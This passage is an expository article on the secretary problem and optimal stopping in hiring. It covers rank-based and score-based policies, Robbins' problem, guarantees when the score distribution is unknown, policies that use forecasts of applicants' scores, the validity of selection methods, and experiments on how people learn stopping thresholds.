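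The policy relaxes its standard in steps. After a share t of the applicants, someone who ranks k-th so far will finish with an average rank of about k/t, because the remaining applicants add better people at the same rate. Let s₁ be the share after which the employer should hire an applicant who is the best so far, s₂ the share after which the second best so far will also do, and so on. At each of these moments, hiring the k-th best so far must be exactly as good as waiting. Working backwards from the end of the search, this condition links each moment to the next:

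(sₖ/sₖ₊₁)^(k+1) = k/(k + 2)

The first five moments come after 25.8, 44.8, 56.4, 64.1 and 69.5 percent of the applicants. The look phase therefore remains but covers only about a quarter of the applicants. At its end, an applicant who is the best so far has an average final rank of 1/s₁ = 3.87, the same average rank the employer can expect by waiting.

The next table compares the policies for 100 applicants with uniform scores.

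| Policy | What the employer uses | Average rank of the person hired | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 percent rule | whether each applicant is best so far | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| Look phase of nine | whether each applicant is best so far | 9.6 | 0.905 |
| Lowest average rank | relative ranks | 3.6 | 0.964 |
| Moser's benchmarks | scores and their distribution | 2.2 | 0.981 |

Most of the improvement over the 37 percent rule comes from changing the policy to suit the aim of hiring for quality, and only a little comes from seeing the scores. The 37 percent rule does badly at this aim because the employer has to hire the last applicant in 37 searches out of 100.

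The rule changes little if the employer would be equally happy with either of the top two applicants. The best policy based on ranks alone rejects the first 35 percent of applicants, then hires the next one who is the best so far. After two thirds of the search, it also accepts an applicant who is the second best so far. This policy succeeds 57 percent of the time. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky (2026), in *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward*, calculate that an employer who knows the distribution of scores can raise the success rate to 80 percent. If the employer would be happy with any of the top five, the success rate is 86 percent using ranks alone and 98 percent for an employer who knows the distribution.

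### Robbins' problem

In the remaining case, the employer sees scores, knows their distribution and wants the lowest average rank. The statistician Herbert Robbins said in 1990 that he hoped to see this problem solved in his lifetime, but it was still unsolved when he died in 2001.

Moser's benchmarks don't give the best possible average rank, even though score and final rank are almost perfectly correlated in a long search. Bruss and Ferguson show that an employer who uses them hires someone with an average rank of 7/3. On average, one later applicant beats the person hired, which alone would give an average rank of 2. The extra third comes from better applicants whom the employer rejected earlier, when the benchmark was higher. These applicants worsen the rank of the person hired but don't affect that person's score.

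The best policy therefore depends on the earlier applicants, and all of their scores can matter. Suppose the twentieth of 100 applicants is at the 97.5th percentile and ranks second so far. The employer has more reason to wait if the leader is at the 97.6th percentile rather than the 98.9th, because one later applicant could then easily beat both.

In October 2026, Goldenshluger and Malinovsky derived a recursion that gives the best policy for any number of applicants. The recursion has to track every earlier score, so they could compute results only up to ten applicants, where the average rank of the person hired is about 1.79. For long searches, this average approaches a limit between 1.908 and about 2.33, but nobody knows the exact value. Gnedin and Carreira write in *Low-dimensional optimal stopping with rank-dependent loss* (2026) that one should not expect a closed formula.

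In *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes*, Brice, Bruss and colleagues (2026) computed policies for up to 100 applicants and found that an employer can come close to the best result by remembering only the two or three best earlier scores.

### When the distribution is unknown

To use Moser's benchmarks, an employer must know the distribution of applicants' scores. An employer who doesn't know it can judge a policy by the share of the best applicant's average score that it guarantees, whatever the distribution. Scores here cannot be negative, and each applicant's score comes independently from the same distribution.

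The 37 percent rule guarantees an employer, on average, at least 1/e, or 0.368, of the best applicant's expected quality, because it hires the best applicant at least that often and no hire or failed search counts for less than zero. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) prove in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* that no policy can guarantee more in a long search, even though this estimate gives no credit for hiring the second best.

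The proof uses a distribution in which the second best applicant is nearly worthless. With 100 applicants, each has a one in 10,000 chance of being a star, who scores at least a million times as much as anyone else. Only about one search in 100 contains a star, but those searches account for almost all of the best applicant's average score. The employer's average result therefore depends on hiring the star when there is one, so the aim is again to hire only the best.

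An employer who knew how high a star scores could wait for that score, so the proof has to rule out every policy that might recognise a star this way, including policies that treat each number differently. With two applicants, a policy is a probability of hiring the first one at each possible score. For any such policy, there is an infinite set of whole-number scores on which these probabilities are almost equal. If all the scores come from that set, the policy in effect ignores them. For longer searches, the proof finds such a set for any policy using Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.

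The guarantee is therefore relevant to jobs in which a rare applicant could be worth more than all the others combined. It is not very informative for an ordinary test. With 100 applicants and uniform scores, the 37 percent rule achieves 81 percent of the best applicant's average score. This percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If nobody scores below 70 and the best applicant averages 125, hiring at random guarantees more than half of the best applicant's average score.

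### What past scores add

A file of past applicants raises this guarantee, as it raised the chance of hiring the best. With n − 1 past scores for n current applicants, Correa, Dütting and colleagues propose the following policy:

1. Use the best score on file as the benchmark for the first applicant, and hire that person if they beat it.
2. Otherwise, add the applicant's score to the file and delete a score at random.
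3. Use the best score now on file as the benchmark for the next applicant, and repeat.

The random deletion keeps the file equivalent to a fresh sample of n − 1 scores. Each applicant the employer interviews therefore has a 1/n chance of beating everyone on file, and an applicant who does scores, on average, as high as the best of n people. The employer hires someone with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is always at least 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. The policy therefore guarantees an average score of at least 63.2 percent of the best applicant's average, counting the result as zero if nobody beats the benchmark.

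*Sample-Driven Optimal Stopping* later found the best possible guarantee for a file of any size. The first four rows of the table are for long searches.

| Past applicants per 100 current ones | Guaranteed share of the best applicant's average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 |
| 25 | 0.460 |
| 50 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.671 |
| Limit for a very large file | 0.745 |

As long as past applicants make up no more than 37 percent of all applicants, past and present, the guarantee is 1/e divided by the current applicants' share of that total. A few dozen past scores therefore add almost nothing if a million people apply.

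Even an employer who knows the distribution of scores exactly cannot guarantee an average hire better than 0.745 times the best applicant's average score, if the guarantee must hold for every distribution and any number of applicants. To approach that figure with n applicants, Correa, Dütting and colleagues needed on the order of n² past scores, or about 10,000 for 100 applicants. *Sample-Driven Optimal Stopping* shows that a fixed multiple of n is enough. With 1,900 past scores for 100 current applicants, the guarantee is at least 95 percent of 0.745, or 0.708. Most distributions allow much better results than the worst case. With uniform scores and 100 applicants, an employer using Moser's benchmarks gets 99 percent of the best applicant's score on average.

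## A track record for each applicant

An employer who has read the applicants' résumés knows something about each of them before the first interview, which makes the look phase seem wasteful. If the most promising of 100 applicants comes tenth, an employer following the 37 percent rule rejects them along with the rest of the first 37. It seems more sensible to learn from the weaker applicants first and interview the strongest later.

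A file of past applicants shows which scores are common, but not which of the current applicants will get them. A résumé is evidence about one applicant, but how far the employer should rely on it depends on how often résumés mislead, which the employer may learn only during the interviews.

### Following the forecasts until one fails

*The Secretary Problem with Predictions* (Fujii and Yoshida, 2023) studies an employer who starts with a forecast of every applicant's score. The applicants still come in random order, each interview reveals the true score, and the employer cannot go back to anyone already rejected. Scores cannot be negative, and the employer wants the hired applicant's score to be as large a fraction of the best applicant's score as possible. Since applicants may lie on their résumés, the model allows the forecasts to be wrong in any way.

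One simple policy is to wait for the favourite, the applicant with the highest forecast. This works perfectly if the forecasts are right and can fail completely if they are wrong. The opposite policy is to ignore the forecasts and use the 37 percent rule, which guarantees 37 percent of the best applicant's score but gains nothing from good forecasts. Fujii and Yoshida look for a policy that meets two aims at once:

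- When the forecasts are accurate, the person hired should be nearly as good as the best applicant.
- However bad the forecasts are, the employer should still get some fixed share of the best applicant's score on average. This share is the policy's floor.

The error of a forecast is its distance from the true score, as a fraction of the true score. A forecast of 90 for someone who scores 100 has an error of 0.1. Let ε be the largest error among all the applicants. An employer who hires the favourite then gets at least this share of the best applicant's score:

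(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

The favourite's true score is at least their forecast divided by 1 + ε. Their forecast is at least as high as the best applicant's, which is at least 1 − ε times the best applicant's true score. The favourite's true score is therefore at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times the best applicant's. For example, suppose two applicants both have forecasts of 96, but one would score 80 and the other 120. Both forecasts are off by 20 percent of the true score, so ε is 0.2, and an employer who picks the weaker applicant gets two thirds of the best score, which equals the bound.

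If forecast errors are at most 0.05, the favourite is worth at least 90 percent as much as the best applicant. That minimum drops to 37 percent when errors can reach 0.46, and the employer could have guaranteed 37 percent without forecasts.

One absurd forecast for a weak applicant would make ε large even if it had no effect on the choice. Fujii and Yoshida therefore show that the employer need only consider how far the favourite's forecast exceeds the favourite's true score and how far it falls short of the best applicant's true score.

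Their policy has two stages:

1. Wait for the favourite and reject everyone else, as long as no forecast has had an error above 0.646.
2. After a larger error, ignore the forecasts and hire the next applicant who is the best so far, but only once 31.3 percent of the search has passed.

An error above 0.646 means the applicant's true score is less than 61 percent of the forecast or more than 2.8 times it. The second stage begins with the applicant whose forecast failed, so the employer may hire that person.

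### An example of the switch

Suppose ten people apply for a sales job, and each applicant's score is the monthly sales they would achieve, in thousands of pounds. The employer forecasts this figure from each résumé and learns the true figure at the interview. With ten applicants, 31.3 percent of the search is about three interviews.

| Interview | Forecast | True score | Error | Best so far? | Decision |
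|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 0.09 | yes | rejects |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 0.10 | yes | rejects |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 0.14 | no | rejects |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | no | stops using the forecasts and rejects |
| 5 | 45 | 42 | 0.07 | no | rejects |
| 6 | 35 | 65 | 0.46 | yes | **hires** |

The favourite, forecast to score 80, would have been interviewed seventh and had a true score of 52. The last three would have scored 47, 40 and 41, so the employer hired the best of the ten.

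If the fourth applicant had scored close to 60, the employer would have kept waiting, rejected the sixth applicant and hired the favourite. Instead, the employer gave up on the forecasts after one bad one. But this switch can also do harm, and the employer would have lost 15 by making it if the favourite had really been worth 80.

The policy needs a scale with a true zero, like sales. The example test has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a forecast of 130 for someone who scores 85 is off by three standard deviations, yet its error under the policy is only 0.53. An employer using that scale would almost never switch.

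### Where the floor comes from

Fujii and Yoshida prove that their policy guarantees 0.215 or (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best applicant's score, whichever is larger. The two are equal when ε is 0.646, so the employer switches at that point.

After a switch, the floor depends on which forecasts were wrong. Suppose the only bad forecast is the favourite's, which was much too high. The employer learns this only at the favourite's interview and by then has rejected everyone who came earlier. To be hired, the best applicant must come after the first 31.3 percent of the search, which has probability 0.687. If the best applicant comes after a share t of the search, the favourite has already appeared with probability t. The employer has not hired anyone else if the best of the earlier applicants came in the first 31.3 percent, which has probability 0.313/t. The product of these two probabilities is 0.313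 for every such t, so the employer succeeds with probability at least 0.687 × 0.313 = 0.215.

Suppose instead that the only bad forecast is the best applicant's, which was much too low. The employer hires this person only if they come after the first 31.3 percent of the search and before the favourite, which has a probability of 0.687²/2, or 0.236. A longer look phase would improve the employer's chances when the favourite is overrated but reduce them in this case. Fujii and Yoshida chose 31.3 percent by a numerical search that balanced these cases against four others.

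The floor is lower than the 37 percent rule's guarantee, and some loss is unavoidable for any policy that does nearly perfectly with accurate forecasts. Fujii and Yoshida show this for policies that make no random choices with an example of four applicants. Anna's forecast is 1,000, and it is correct. Ben, Carla and David each have a forecast of 1, but their true scores could be a million, a billion and a trillion. Suppose a policy had a floor above one quarter:

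1. If Anna comes before any bad forecast has appeared, all the forecasts may be right, so the employer must hire her.
2. Suppose only Ben's forecast is wrong. In 12 of the 24 possible orders, Anna comes before Ben and the employer misses him. Ben comes first in six of the other orders and later, but still before Anna, in the remaining six.
3. To succeed in more than six of the 24 orders, the employer must sometimes hire Ben when he comes first. At that point the employer knows nothing about the rest of the order, so a policy without random choices must always hire him.
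4. By the same argument, the employer must hire Carla or David if either comes first with a score far above the forecast.
5. If all three forecasts are wrong, the employer therefore hires whoever comes first, and gets David, the best, only a quarter of the time.

Random choices allow a higher floor, but Fujii and Yoshida prove that it cannot exceed 0.348. *Constrained Online Selection with Predictions* (Beyhaghi, He and Musco, 2026) reports that Choo and Ling have since lowered this limit to one third. The highest floor anyone has proved so far for random order is 0.221.

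A forecast of the top score alone is much less useful than a forecast for each applicant. Fujii and Yoshida compare their policy with an earlier one by Antoniadis and colleagues for an employer who has only the top-score forecast. With the same floor of 0.215, the earlier policy guarantees at most about 66 percent of the best score even when the forecast is exact, while an employer with an exact forecast for each applicant is guaranteed 100 percent.

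### When to interview the favourite

Most employers can decide whom to interview first. Karisani, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026) give the employer this freedom in *The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order*, and find that it is a mistake to interview the favourite either first or last.

If the favourite comes first and the forecast looks right, the employer has to hire them immediately, without interviewing a later applicant who had a modest forecast but would have been far better. If the favourite comes last, the employer rejects everyone else while waiting and has nobody left to hire if the favourite disappoints.

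Karisani and colleagues put the favourite 64 percent of the way through the search and keep the other applicants in random order. They suspect that ordering the others too would add little. If a forecast has an error above 0.58, their employer stops using the forecasts and hires no one until the first 37 percent of the search is over.

A fixed place for the favourite creates a new problem when theirs is the first bad forecast but they are still the best applicant so far. Always hiring them would leave no chance for a much better applicant who came later, while always rejecting them would fail whenever the favourite really was the best. The employer therefore hires the favourite with probability 0.27 in this situation. If another forecast has already failed, the probability is 0.46.

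| Policy | Interview order | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fujii and Yoshida | random | 0.215 |
| Karisani and colleagues | random | 0.221 |
| Karisani and colleagues | favourite at 64 percent | 0.262 |
| 37 percent rule, ignoring the forecasts | random | 0.368 |

The first three policies also guarantee (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) when that is higher. Choosing when to interview the favourite adds about four percentage points to the floor, while the random choices alone add less than one. An employer who trusts the forecasts completely can skip these policies and save time by interviewing the favourite first.

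Like the 37 percent rule's guarantee for average quality, these floors matter most when one applicant could be worth many times as much as the rest.

Beyhaghi and colleagues found a simpler way to treat the first applicant whose forecast fails. The employer hires this person with probability p and otherwise applies the 37 percent rule to those still to come. Hiring yields the applicant's score, while rejecting them yields at least 1/e of the best remaining score. The two possibilities have equal weight when p = (1 − p)/e, so p is 1/(e + 1), or about 0.27. The floor is only 0.134, but the method also works for employers who fill several posts with a quota for each job category.

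Bad forecasts do less damage when there are many posts, because one mistake no longer ruins the result. Yuan, Cai and colleagues (*Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions*, 2026) prove that an employer hiring k people loses at most 32/√k of the best possible total, however wrong the forecasts are. For 10,000 posts that is 32 percent. For 1,024 or fewer it is 100 percent or more, which guarantees nothing.

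### A forecast of the whole distribution

An employer might forecast how common each score will be among the applicants, rather than each applicant's score, perhaps from a consultant's survey of the labour market. If the forecast is correct, an employer who uses the falling benchmarks for a known distribution hires the best applicant 58 percent of the time, but if it is wrong, the chance of doing so may have no guaranteed minimum. For example, if the forecast puts every score between 200 and 300 and the true scores are between 0 and 100, nobody reaches a benchmark and the employer ends up with the last applicant.

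The three-stage policy from *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* limits this damage by using the benchmarks only in the middle stage, after the look phase. Suppose the middle stage starts after a fraction *a* of the applicants and ends after a fraction *b*. In the worst case, the forecast makes the benchmarks either so low that everyone reaches them or so high that nobody does. The employer is then using an ordinary look phase of length *a* in the first case or *b* in the second, and succeeds with probability −*a* log *a* or −*b* log *b*. To guarantee a particular minimum probability of success, the employer chooses *a* and *b* so that both expressions equal it.

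When the forecast is right, the success probability in a long search is:

floor + ∫∫ (e^(−ct/(1−s)) / t) dt ds

Here t runs from s to 1, s runs from a to b, and c is the constant 0.804 from the falling benchmarks. The table lists the formula's values for several floors.

| Floor | Look phase ends at | Benchmarks end at | Success if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
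| 25.0% | 12% | 70% | 54% |
| 30.0% | 17% | 61% | 51% |
| 33.3% | 22% | 54% | 48% |
| 34.7% | 25% | 50% | 46% |
| 36.8% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

An employer who accepts a floor of 33.3 percent instead of 36.8 raises the chance of success by more than 11 percentage points when the forecast is right. Choosing at random between the 37 percent rule and the falling benchmarks would help much less. To keep the same floor, the employer would have to use the 37 percent rule nine times out of ten, and would succeed only 39 percent of the time when the forecast is right.

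The benchmarks in this policy depend on the original forecast and do not change with the scores the employer sees. An employer who noticed after ten interviews that every score was far outside the forecast range would naturally stop using the forecast. The paper leaves policies that learn from the scores to future work.

Kehne and Kesselheim obtain similar results for an employer who wants a high average score. Their policy uses a single benchmark in the middle stage. If the forecast is right, it guarantees this share of the best applicant's average score:

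floor + e^−a − e^−b

With no floor, a is 0 and b is 1, and the formula gives 63 percent. With a floor of 25 percent it gives 64 percent, so this much protection does not lower the figure compared with using one benchmark throughout. Raising the floor to 33.3 percent lowers the figure to 55 percent. With a correct forecast and no floor, the best possible policy guarantees 74.5 percent.

Résumés may also give the employer a different distribution for each applicant. One applicant's record might point to a score between 70 and 80, while another's is so thin that anything from 40 to 100 is possible. If all these distributions are correct and the applicants come in random order, *Prophets, Secretaries, and Maximizing the Probability of Choosing the Best* shows that the employer can still hire the best applicant about 58 percent of the time, provided no applicant starts out very likely to be the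 best. Nuti later proved the same result without this condition. How much the employer could gain by choosing the interview order was left as an open problem.

### How well scores predict performance

In all of these models, the employer learns at the interview exactly how good an applicant is. Real interviews and tests only give an estimate. Industrial psychologists measure the estimate's accuracy by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance on the job. A validity of 1 means that scores predict performance perfectly, and 0 means that they don't predict it at all.

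To find out what a score implies about performance, measure both in standard units, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let x be the score, y the performance and r the validity. If the employer predicts performance as b times the score, the average squared error is:

average of (y − bx)² = 1 − 2br + b²

This is smallest when b equals r. The best prediction is therefore the validity times the score:

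expected performance = r × x

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls every prediction towards the average. If scores and performance are jointly normal, the formula gives the exact average performance of people with that score. Their performance varies around this average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

With a validity of 0.42, an applicant who scores two standard deviations above average should perform 0.84 standard deviations above average. If scores and performance were both on a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, a score of 130 would predict a performance of about 113. Actual performance varies around this prediction, with a standard deviation 0.91 times the overall one, so the applicant has an 18 percent chance of performing below average and a 10 percent chance of performing at 130 or above.

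The figure of 0.42 is the average validity of structured interviews, in which the employer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers the same way. It comes from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 review by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues that found earlier estimates for many selection methods were 0.10 to 0.20 too high.

The earlier estimates were too high because reviewers overcorrected for missing data. A firm can observe the performance of only the people it hired. If it hired only high scorers on a test, their scores are close together, and the correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. When a firm has hired the top half of applicants by test score, the standard correction raises the correlation by 67 percent. But in about 80 percent of studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees,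 whom the firm had usually chosen by some other method. The right correction for those studies is generally less than 10 percent, yet reviewers had applied the large one to every study.

The next table uses figures from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares the new estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 review. The last two columns follow from the validity, r, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. When an employer compares two applicants, the higher scorer is the better performer with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

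| Selection method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Expected performance at a score of +2 | Chance that the higher scorer of two performs better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | +0.84 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | +0.80 | 63% |
| Scored questionnaire about the applicant's background | 0.35 | 0.38 | +0.76 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | +0.66 | 61% |
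| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.23 | +0.46 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | +0.38 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | +0.14 | 52% |

The 2022 review put the validity of mental ability tests at 0.31, and the lower figure here comes from a later update. Some psychologists dispute the revisions, especially for these tests, and argue that the revised figures depend too much on the reviewers' judgement about which studies to correct.

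Validity also varies widely between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, a structured interview has a validity below 0.18, so a score of +2 predicts performance below +0.36. Combining methods helps modestly. Across all the combinations of five common methods that Sackett and colleagues examined, including each method alone, the average validity was 0.47.

These figures show that a well-designed questionnaire about an applicant's background has almost the same validity as a structured interview, so when the two disagree sharply, the interview may be the one that is wrong. This is a problem for the policy of switching when a forecast fails, which treats the interview as the truth and the résumé as the doubtful evidence. The number of years of experience on a résumé, however, is hardly worth using as a forecast.

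### The top scorer and the best performer

An employer who says they hired the best applicant usually means the one with the highest score. Suppose 100 people apply and the employer interviews them all before hiring the top scorer. The top score averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.42, that person's job performance averages only 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly 20 of the other 99 would have done the job better. The top scorer has about an 8 percent chance of being the best performer.

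A good stopping policy has much less of an advantage if success means hiring the best performer rather than the top scorer. With 100 applicants, the 37 percent rule hires the top scorer 37 percent of the time, but the best performer only about 5 percent. The falling benchmarks hire the top scorer 58 percent of the time and the best performer about 6 percent. The advantage shrinks from 21 percentage points to one or two, so an employer who wants the best performer would gain more from a better interview than from a better stopping policy.

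It is easier to defend the less ambitious claim that the top scorer of the 100 is in the top fifth for performance, which has about a 59 percent chance of being true. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of percentile goal for someone who selects several options after seeing noisy scores for all of them. It shows that the chance of success depends only on how closely the ranking by score follows the ranking by true value. Making the test harder or marking it differently affects this chance only if it changes that relationship.

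For an employer who wants high average performance, shrinkage does not change the order of the applicants, so Moser's benchmarks for scores stay the same. But when each interview costs money, shrinkage changes how long a search is worth continuing. In the earlier example with an unlimited supply of applicants, each interview cost the equivalent of 1.5 points, the benchmark was about 113.5, and the search took a little over five interviews on average.

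That calculation assumed that a point of score was worth a point of performance. With a validity of 0.42, a point of score is worth only 0.42 of a point of performance, so the employer needs an average improvement of 1.5/0.42, or about 3.6 points of score, to justify another interview. The benchmark drops to about 106 and the average search to just under three interviews. An unstructured interview has a validity of 0.19, which lowers the benchmark to about 96.5. That is below the average score, and 59 percent of applicants would reach it.

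## An experiment in which players learned the distribution

Few managers calculate benchmarks, but a manager who has often filled the same post may have learned what a good applicant looks like. Goldstein and colleagues compare a manager making a first hire, with only a vague idea of who will apply, to the same manager making a 50th hire after hundreds of interviews. The manager's choices should improve with this experience, but earlier laboratory studies had found no sign that people get better at the secretary problem with practice.

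### The game

Goldstein and colleagues put a version of the problem online. Players read that an evil dictator had captured them and would kill them unless they picked the box with the most money. They opened the boxes one at a time, saw the amount in each, and could stop only at the box they had just opened. The website marked every amount that was the best so far and warned players who tried to stop at any other. After each game it revealed the contents of all the boxes.

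The website gave each player either 7 or 15 boxes and one of three distributions, chosen at random, and kept both the same in every game. Players knew nothing about the distribution beforehand, not even that the maximum was $100 million.

| Distribution | Typical amounts | Average gap between the best and second best of 15 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | mostly below $10 million | $14.5 million |
| Medium | spread evenly from 0 to $100 million | $6.2 million |
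| High | mostly above $98 million | $80,000 |

The experiment had 6,537 players, who played 48,336 games. Half the players played at least five games, and about one in ten played 16 or more. Many came from a popular blog and a behavioural economics newsletter, so they may have been more interested in puzzles than most managers are.

The players had no money at stake, but this may not have made them careless. Hsiao and Kemp (2020) found in *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem* that people paid a commission did no better than people paid a flat fee.

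### A learner with a perfect memory

To find out how fast anyone could learn this game, Goldstein and colleagues simulated a player who knows the percentile benchmarks from the start but not which amounts they correspond to. This learner remembers every amount it has seen, in the current game and earlier ones, and estimates percentiles from them:

estimated percentile = (number of lower amounts + half the number of equal amounts) / number of amounts seen

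An amount counts as equal to itself, so the first one gets an estimate of 0.50. If the second is higher, it gets 0.75 and the first drops to 0.25.

In the first game, the highest of N amounts gets an estimate of 1 − 1/(2N), whatever the amounts are. With 15 boxes, a best-so-far amount in the fifth box gets 0.900, which is below the benchmark of 0.924. In the sixth box it gets 0.917, which is above the benchmark of 0.916. The learner therefore rejects the first five boxes and takes the next one that is the best so far, as the 37 percent rule requires. With seven boxes, the same calculation leads the learner to reject the first two, which also matches the rule. So a player who knows the best benchmarks but has no experience of the distribution follows the 37 percent rule.

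The learner then uses the values it remembers from earlier games instead of a look phase. A learner that opened at least nine of the 15 boxes in its first game will stop at the first box of the second game if that box beats every box it opened before. Its success rate rose steeply over the first three games and within seven games reached about 60 percent, the maximum for a known distribution.

### How fast people improved

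In their first game, players won less often than the 37 percent rule would have. They matched its success rate by about the second game, then gained another 10 to 15 percentage points to come within 5 to 10 points of the maximum. Over the first ten games, their success rate rose by about 25 points.

This rise could be misleading if people who were good at the game from the start also played more games. Goldstein and colleagues therefore looked separately at those who played at least seven games. These players improved in much the same way, so most of the rise must come from learning.

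In their first games, players stopped about a quarter of the time at amounts that were the best so far but below the benchmark. Even when an amount was far above the benchmark, they stopped at most three quarters of the time. Both errors became less common with practice.

The best policy wins equally often with all three distributions, but people won least often with the high one, where they were more likely to stop too soon. Perhaps $98.9 million is hard to turn down, even when most of the other boxes hold about as much. An employer whose applicants all have impressive qualifications may also be tempted to hire too soon.

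The players also had to learn from results that partly depended on luck. Players who stopped too soon in the first game but still won were more likely to stop early in the second game than those who stopped too soon and lost. By the fifth game, this difference had disappeared.

### Whether the players used benchmarks

Goldstein and colleagues compared several models of how players decided whether to stop at a best-so-far box. They fitted each model to some of the decisions and tested how well it predicted the rest. The models included:

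- a fixed chance of stopping at each box, regardless of the amount;
- a look phase of some length, then the next amount that is the best so far;
- a separate benchmark for each box.

The first model best predicted how people played their first games. With seven boxes, the data favoured it over the look phase model by a factor of about 10^21. Even when players knew nothing about the distribution, as the 37 percent rule assumes, they did not behave as if they were following it.

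Separate benchmarks for each box gave the best predictions from the second game on with 7 boxes and from the third game on with 15. With 7 boxes, the estimated benchmarks fell from box to box, as they should, and by the fourth game the margin of error around each one included the ideal value. In games five to eight, the margins around one or two benchmarks again excluded the ideal value.

These estimates describe the players as a group, so some individuals may have been far too strict and others far too lenient. *Cognitive models of sequential choice in the optimal stopping task* challenges the assumption that people use benchmarks. A player who relied on something else, such as memories of similar games, could still make choices that look as if they came from falling benchmarks.

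### Why earlier studies found no learning

In 1997 Seale and Rapoport showed participants only relative ranks, so there was no distribution to learn. In 2006 Lee told participants that the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, so they did not need to learn the distribution either. The same year, Campbell and Lee also told people the distribution and added detailed feedback and cash rewards, but found "no evidence people learn to perform better in any condition".

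Goldstein and colleagues think their result differs mainly because their players began without knowing the distribution and could learn it as they played. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that Campbell and Lee had only 12 to 14 people in each condition and compared blocks of 40 games. If most learning takes place in the first ten games, it would be over long before the first block ended.

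*Feedback Promotes Learning and Knowledge of the Distribution of Values Hinders Exploration* (Bugbee and Gonzalez, 2024) reports a later experiment that supports the simpler explanation. In it, 256 people played 50 games each with ten boxes, and about half of them were told the distribution of values. Success rates rose over the 50 games, and the rise did not differ significantly between the two groups. Those who knew the distribution found the best box 39 percent of the time and the others 42 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People can therefore improve even when they know the distribution, presumably by learning how high to set their standards.

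### Earlier games as a file of past applicants

By the third game, a player knows something about the distribution but doesn't know it exactly, so neither the 37 percent rule nor the performance of someone with exact knowledge is a fair comparison. Correa and colleagues therefore treat the boxes from earlier games as past applicants. In game i, past applicants make up a share (i − 1)/i of the total, which is one half in the second game and two thirds in the third. The falling benchmarks for a file of that size then show how well the player could have done.

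The first past scores are far more useful than later ones, which also helps explain why people improved early and then only a little.

Correa and colleagues ran the policy on the games people had played, filling unopened boxes with random amounts from the same distribution. Over the first nine games, the players' success rate rose along with the policy's. The gap narrowed slightly at first and was stable from the fourth game on. After a few games, about 80 percent of players (slightly fewer with 15 boxes) were choosing nearly as well as the policy. Correa and colleagues conclude that people used a similar but slightly worse policy from the start.

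The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Any two success rates that climb quickly and then level off will rise together, even if the players and the policy make different choices. The 80 percent figure is also generous, since it includes anyone whose box ranked within one place of the policy's. A player who took the second best box when the policy found the best would count as nearly optimal despite losing the game. In first games, a model that ignored the amounts predicted people's choices better than one that used benchmarks.

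The stable gap suggests that after about four games, people were improving roughly as fast as their growing information allowed. From the third game on, a fixed benchmark taken from the earlier games did only a few percentage points worse on the same data than the falling benchmarks, so an employer would lose little by using the simpler policy.

### Stopping too soon

People who play these games lose more often by stopping too soon than by waiting too long. In two experiments reported in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006) found that this happens even when players see only ranks.

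van de Wouw, McKay and Furl (2024), in *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions*, tested three possible reasons. People might use a look phase of the wrong length, find each extra option tiresome to consider, or expect later options to be worse than they really are. Participants chose mobile phone contracts from sequences of 10 to 14 real prices. In most of the experiments, pessimism about later prices explained the largest number of people's choices. A pessimist of this kind behaves like an employer whose benchmarks come from a weaker population.

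Van de Wouw and colleagues inferred this pessimism from people's choices, without asking them what prices they expected. If the inference is right, seeing the whole distribution does not remove the pessimism. In one condition, participants first rated each of the 90 possible prices twice, and they still stopped much too soon.

When participants earned rewards only for choosing one of the three best prices, they stopped searching much earlier than they should have. When they were simply told to get as good a price as possible, they searched about as much as before, but the best policy called for a shorter search, so the shortfall shrank or disappeared except in longer sequences. The amount people naturally search therefore suits an employer who wants a good hire better than one who will accept only the best.

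*Full-Information Optimal-Stopping Problems* (Singmann, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people choose better when someone works out the benchmarks for them. In the experiment, 117 people each went through 200 sequences of ten plane ticket prices and earned more for choosing cheaper tickets. Everyone first practised estimating the distribution of prices. One group then saw a chart of it at every step, and another also saw the best benchmark and whether the current price met it. Neither group did significantly better than people who had no such help.

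Participants paid $158 on average, compared with $155 under the best policy and $180 for a ticket chosen at random, so they achieved 88 percent of the possible saving. People who could see the benchmark were less likely to stop too soon early in the sequence, but like everyone else they held out too long near the end. Each group given extra help had only about 35 members, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, managers who are given a table of benchmarks may not follow it.

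### What a manager never finds out

Goldstein and colleagues showed their players every box after every game, but a manager who hires the seventh of 15 applicants never meets the other eight. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* points out that someone who stops searching cannot learn the true rank of their choice, because they never see the remaining options.

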